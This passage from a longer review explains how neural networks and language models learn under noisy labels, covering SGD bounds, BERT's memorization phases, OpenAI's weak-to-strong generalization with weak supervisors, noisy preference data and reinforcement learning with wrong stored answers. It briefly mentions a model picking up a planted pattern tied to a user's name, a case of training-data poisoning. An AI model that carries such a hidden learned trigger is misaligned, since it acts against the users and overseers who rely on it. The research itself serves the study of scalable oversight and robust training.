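Frei, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width*, proved a guarantee that holds however the attacker chooses the labels. The true rule must be linear, with two classes separated by a flat boundary. The network has one trained hidden layer of any width and any starting weights, and SGD uses each training example once. Let OPT be the share of labels that the best linear classifier gets wrong, which here is the attacker's noise rate. At some step during training, the network's expected error is then at most of order

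- OPT · log(1/OPT)/γ, if no input lies closer than γ to the boundary
- √OPT · log(1/OPT), if the inputs are spread out without a gap, as in a Gaussian cloud

The proof tracks the alignment between the network's weights and the best linear classifier. While the error is large compared with the bound, this alignment grows at least in proportion to the number of steps T, but the size of the weights grows only in proportion to √T. The alignment can't exceed the size of the weights, so the error must fall within a limited number of steps. The argument doesn't depend on the network's width, so extra capacity doesn't weaken the bound.

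The guarantee is numerically weak. With 1% of the labels wrong and no gap, √OPT · log(1/OPT) is already 46%, and the bound multiplies this by a constant. The guarantee also doesn't identify the right step or cover repeated passes through the data, which is when networks memorize.

Frei and colleagues used two clouds of points, one per class, and flipped every label in a strip on both sides of the boundary between them, about 16% of all points. They also flipped 10% of the remaining labels at random. A network of the kind in the theorem ignored the strip and learned a nearly straight boundary close to the true one. A network with three hidden layers learned the strip's false labels, and so did a network with one hidden layer after the researchers let it train more of its parameters and chose suitable starting weights. These two networks scored higher than the first on test data with the same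 flipped strip because they reproduced the attacker's false labels.

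## Does the order hold when language models learn from flawed supervision?

Language models usually learn the correct behavior first when the errors in their supervision are random. When the errors follow a pattern, as a weaker supervisor's mistakes do, this early correct phase can end before the model finishes its first pass through the training set. With real annotation mistakes, there may be no correct phase.

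### What pretraining changes

Most of the networks described so far started from random parameters, but a language model has already trained on a huge amount of text before it sees any labels. Its features may therefore already represent the concept behind the labels, such as whether a review is favorable. Fine-tuning, the further training on a particular task, usually lasts only a few epochs.

In the fixed-kernel model, this means that examples sharing the concept start out similar, so the concept has a large eigenvalue and the model can learn it in a few steps. But pretrained features also represent the length of a text, its tone and the kind of person who might have written it. If the errors depend on one of these properties, the model can learn the errors quickly too.

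Short training also limits which errors can do harm. During the first epoch, every example is new to the model, so it can't have memorized that example's label. Any wrong answers it learns then must come from errors that many examples share.

### Random errors in fine-tuning data

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, to find names of people, places and organizations in text. They randomly changed up to 50% of the training labels and saw three phases:

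- Fitting, in which accuracy rises quickly on both training and validation data.
- Settling, in which both stay almost constant for several epochs. BERT ignores the wrong labels, and matches them less often than random guessing would.
- Memorization, in which BERT fits the wrong labels and validation performance drops.

With 30% of the labels changed, validation performance in the settling phase was only 0.9% lower than with clean data. The phase was shorter with more noise, but still long enough that the exact stopping epoch mattered little. After four epochs, the wrong labels could be identified from the training losses alone, with an F-score of 94% at 10% noise and 98% at 50% noise.

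The settling phase required pretraining. The same network with random starting parameters had no such phase and performed worse overall. Pretraining wasn't sufficient, though, since an image network pretrained on ImageNet began memorizing wrong CIFAR-10 labels immediately.

BERT was equally slow to learn rare classes. When Tänzer and colleagues removed most of the sentences that mention locations, BERT needed about 25 such sentences to predict that class at all and about 100 to predict it reasonably well. BERT therefore resisted learning isolated labels whether they were wrong or correct, as early-stopped image networks do.

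*NoiseBench* (2024) compared language models fine-tuned for the same kind of task on labels with real annotation errors and on labels with simulated class-dependent errors. In the early epochs, models trained with simulated errors agreed better with the correct labels than with the noisy ones. Models trained with real errors agreed better with the noisy labels throughout training.

Even random errors substantially reduce accuracy when they are almost frequent enough that the true label is no longer the most common one. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped labels in a task that classifies reviews as positive or negative. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning.

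| Model | Correct labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, so differences of a few points may be chance. The drops in performance at 40% are too large to be chance. By the formula for two classes, a learner needs 25 times as much data at that noise rate as with clean labels, and 2.8 times as much at 20%.

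In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small Transformers from scratch to add four-digit numbers, with 5% of the 40,000 training answers wrong. By step 4,000 the network gave the correct answer to nearly all the mislabeled sums, and after step 5,000 it began to memorize the wrong answers. Liu and Lu had found the reverse order in modular addition. The difference probably comes from the task, because Du and colleagues measured the first digit of the answer, which sums of similar size usually share.

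After the network had memorized the wrong answers, it still computed the correct ones and switched to the wrong ones only in its last layers. Predictions that the researchers read out from the second of its four layers were correct for about half of the mislabeled sums and matched the wrong label for about a tenth.

### A strong model with a weak supervisor

Researchers at OpenAI studied a kind of flawed supervision that may become common as models outgrow the people who train them. For *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues replaced the human supervisor with a small language model and proceeded in three steps:

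1. Fine-tune the small model on correct labels for half of the data, and use its predictions on the other half as "weak labels".
2. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. Fine-tune the same larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

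If the supervisor gets 60% right, the student gets 75% right and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly recovers none of that gap.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but they also learned some of the supervisors' errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first epoch. To measure this drop, Burns and colleagues tested the student against correct labels during training and recorded its highest accuracy.

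| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary fine-tuning | Gain from stopping at the best moment |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets, such as judging sentiment or answering science questions | More than 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | 15 points over the end of training, 10 points over stopping by weak labels |
| Predicting which of two chatbot responses people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | About 5 points |
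| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models are close in size | Not reported |

The gains are percentage points of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the ceiling, so with a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 90%, a 15-point gain would mean 4.5 points of accuracy. Stopping at the best moment requires correct labels, which a real supervisor of this kind wouldn't have. Checking against held-out weak labels works well for random noise, but the 10-point difference on language tasks shows that it is a poor substitute here, because a student that imitates the supervisor's errors scores higher on such a check.

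The best method on the language tasks resembles early-learning regularization, in that the student's own predictions become part of its target. Instead of the weak label alone, the student trains toward

(1 − α) × weak label + α × the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

where α rises from zero to as much as 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the supervisor gives a correct statement a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.7, which rounds to 1. The target is then 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 = 0.8, so the example pushes the student further away from the supervisor's mistake. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. It also reduced the benefit of ideal stopping. Like ELR, the method depends on the student's early answers being right, and for small students it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

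### Errors that a student can learn

A small model's mistakes follow a pattern because it applies the same flawed method to every input. For example, a supervisor that judges reviews by counting positive words will label every sarcastic review "positive". A larger student model may recognize sarcasm, but the rule "many positive words" matches all of the supervisor's labels, while the rule "favorable review" doesn't match the labels on sarcastic reviews. More data can't correct this, and Burns and colleagues point out that a student with unlimited weak labels should copy its supervisor exactly. The student does better than its supervisor only while it still relies mostly on the concept it learned in pretraining.

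They tested how much the pattern of errors matters by comparing different kinds of error at the same error rate. In one experiment, they trained linear classifiers on a language model's features for a set of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's method exactly, and it hardly improved on its supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student became far more accurate than its labels. When the labels contained both kinds of error, the student removed the random errors and kept the supervisor's.

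The same difference appeared during fine-tuning. With a weak model's labels, the student often generalized for a while and then learned the errors. It learned them much faster when the wrong labels were on the longest texts, which are easy to identify. With random errors, it often improved until training ended.

In the most extreme test, each prompt stated the supervisor's opinion, so copying it took no skill. Ordinary fine-tuning recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% in the original tasks. The confidence method recovered about 5%, compared with about 80%.

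Several remedies for random noise, including a noise-tolerant loss, stronger weight decay, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), did little against the supervisors' errors. LoRA restricts fine-tuning to a small set of changes to the weights. According to the literature review in *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, earlier work found LoRA more robust than full fine-tuning at label noise rates of 20% to 60%, because its restriction leaves little room for memorization. The restriction doesn't help when the errors follow a simple rule, because the model can learn the rule with few changes.

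Fine-tuning on weak labels improved the student's internal features. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train linear classifiers on the final features of several models, then averaged the results over some of the language tasks. Accuracy was 72% with the original model's features and 78% with the features of a model fine-tuned on weak labels, noticeably higher than the accuracy of the fine-tuned model's own answers. Full fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82%. As in the addition networks, part of the damage was in how the model turned its features into an answer.

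### Why stopping early can beat the teacher

A student can outperform its supervisor without any pretraining. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows this for two-layer networks that keep a random first layer and train only the output weights. The teacher has few hidden units and learns from the true function, while the student has many more units and learns only from the teacher's outputs.

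Let the true function have an average squared size of 1 and the teacher an average squared error of L = 0.1. Since the teacher makes the best possible use of its few units, its output is 0.9 times the true function plus an unrelated part of squared size 0.09. Its error is therefore (1 − 0.9)² + 0.09 = 0.1. Now suppose the student learns the true function's pattern 100 times as fast as the unrelated part. With a fixed kernel, its error over time is:

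| Training time | Student's error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.186 |
| 5 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 |

Between times 5 and 20, the student has learned what the teacher got right but almost none of the teacher's errors, so the student's error is at most about an eighth of the teacher's. If training continues, the student reproduces the teacher's function, including its errors.

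Medvedev and colleagues proved that if training stops at the right time, the student's error can be as low as about L^1.49 for networks with the standard ReLU activation and about L² for linear networks, where L is the teacher's error. If the teacher's error is 0.01, the student's could be as low as roughly 0.001 with ReLU and 0.0001 with a linear network. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) sharpens the exponent and derives a threshold for when the student improves on its teacher.

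They also proved that the student's error can never fall below ¾L². The student's output starts at zero and moves toward the teacher's along each pattern, never past it. Geometrically, it stays inside the ball whose diameter runs from zero to the teacher's function. The point of that ball closest to the true function has a squared error of

4L² / (√(1 + 3L) + √(1 − L))²

which is at least ¾L² for every L. With L = 0.1 it is 0.0092, so the student in the table comes close to the best possible result.

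This limit doesn't apply to a pretrained model because its output doesn't start at zero. It may begin fine-tuning closer to the true function than any student in the theorem can get. The upper bounds depend on the teacher's errors lying mostly in patterns that the student learns slowly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds for classification that lead to the same advice to avoid training the student for too long.

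### Flipped preferences

Developers often fine-tune chatbots on preference data, in which a person or another model has marked the better of two responses to a prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of the marked response relative to the other. As in two-class classification, a flipped label pushes in exactly the opposite direction, so with 30% of the labels flipped at random, the initial push toward the better response is 40% as strong as it would be with correct labels.

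*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that the performance of models trained with DPO or a related method, SimPO, dropped rapidly as the share of flipped labels rose. Methods designed for noisy preferences held up better. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives suspicious comparisons less weight. In experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19,852 comparisons, its models beat a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels 53.4% of the time with 10% of the labels flipped and 55.1% of the time with 30% flipped.

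A method that only undid the flips could at best match training on the original labels, so part of the gain probably comes from restraining training in general or from discounting errors already in the original data. Consistent with this, much of the weight the method removed came from pairs that had not been flipped. Flipped pairs accounted for about a quarter of the removed weight when 10% of the labels were flipped, and about half when 30% were. That is 1.7 to 2.6 times the share expected by chance, but far less precise than the detection of wrong labels in BERT's training data.

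*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also tested flips that depend on response length, a pattern a language model can easily detect. Its method gives less weight to the kind of comparison in which flips were most common. These preference experiments mainly compare finished models, so they are weaker evidence about the order of learning than the experiments of Burns and colleagues, in which student models learned weak preference labels and then lost accuracy within one epoch.

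### Rewards for wrong answers

Training for reasoning models usually includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each final answer with a stored one, and training makes the matching attempts more likely. If the stored answer is wrong, the program rewards attempts that reach the same wrong answer.

A wrong label has a different effect here than in classification, because the model has to produce the wrong answer itself before training can reinforce it. In the common algorithm GRPO, each attempt's push is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Take eight attempts at a problem, of which four are correct:

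- If no attempt matches the wrong stored answer, all rewards are zero and so is every push. The problem teaches the model nothing.
- If one attempt matches it, that attempt gets a push of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38, including the four correct ones.

Random wrong answers mostly waste training data, while plausible mistakes harm the model's learning. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call these inactive and active noisy labels, respectively. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong stored answers. Early in training, the share of problems for which the model's most frequent answer was correct rose at a similar rate in both halves. Later, it kept rising for the correctly labeled problems and lagged for the others.

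Their explanation is that solving one problem correctly improves the skills needed for the others. In their theorem, the correct answer keeps gaining on the wrong label if the noise rate is below

γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

where G_c and G_n are the average strengths of the pushes from correct and wrong labels, and γ measures how much learning one correct answer helps with another. If the pushes are equally strong, the limit is 50% for γ = 1 and 20% for γ = 0.25. The theorem also assumes that the model prefers the correct answer to the wrong label from the start, so it doesn't cover mistakes that the model itself is inclined to make.

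Yang and colleagues use the early phase to correct labels. When the model's most frequent answer to a problem stays the same over time and becomes steadily more common, they replace the problem's label with that answer. They trained on 800 problems and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. With inactive wrong labels and no corrections, accuracy fell from 44.5% at a noise rate of 10% to 36.1% at 50%. With the corrections, it was 44.9% at both noise rates.

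Researchers disagree about how much noise this kind of training tolerates. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found results close to those with clean data at up to 30% wrong answers in most settings, and at up to 70% for Qwen models on mathematics and science. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of noise. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise rate rose, with measurable losses at 20% to 30%, and algorithms meant to reduce these losses didn't prevent them. With every label wrong, accuracy on a set of hard competition problems was 11.4% lower than with clean data, and the model's solutions were about 30% shorter. The two results are compatible if losses at moderate noise are small, but the first depends heavily on the model.

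Llama models reached high training rewards almost as quickly with wrong stored answers as with correct ones, which suggests that they were memorizing. On mathematics, they did worse on new problems once half of the answers were wrong. Rahman and colleagues trace the difference to reasoning faithfulness, or how well a model's written steps support its final answer. Llama's steps often didn't lead to the rewarded answers it gave. Such a model can learn to give any answer without changing its reasoning, which a model whose steps determine its answer can't do.

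They then changed this property directly by fine-tuning a small Llama model on written-out reasoning, which made it generalize despite noisy rewards. Additional pretraining on mathematical text strengthened the effect. Fine-tuning on only the final solutions to the same problems did not make the model generalize.

### Does pretraining favor the truth or the error?

Pretraining could strengthen the protection by making the true rule easier to learn, or weaken it by making the supervisor's errors just as easy to imitate. The effects of pretraining on BERT and Llama support the first possibility. So does a trend in the weak-to-strong experiments, where larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that better pretrained image models did better when fine-tuned under web noise.

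The evidence supports the other possibility when the errors match something the model already represents. The students that most quickly learned wrong labels on long texts could easily tell which texts were long. Pretraining also didn't stop a language model from learning Allegro sellers' filing mistakes, or Clarke and colleagues' model from picking up a planted pattern tied to a user's name.

In the fixed-kernel model, both effects can occur at once, and the outcome depends on how much faster the model learns the true rule than the errors. Pretraining on ordinary text helps a model recognize a favorable review, but does little to help it represent the particular mistakes of a smaller network. Human mistakes are common in that text, so pretraining does more to help a model represent them. Burns and colleagues therefore warn that their results may be too optimistic about future models, which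 will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. They suggest testing this with human supervisors who are much less capable than the model, such as third-grade students.
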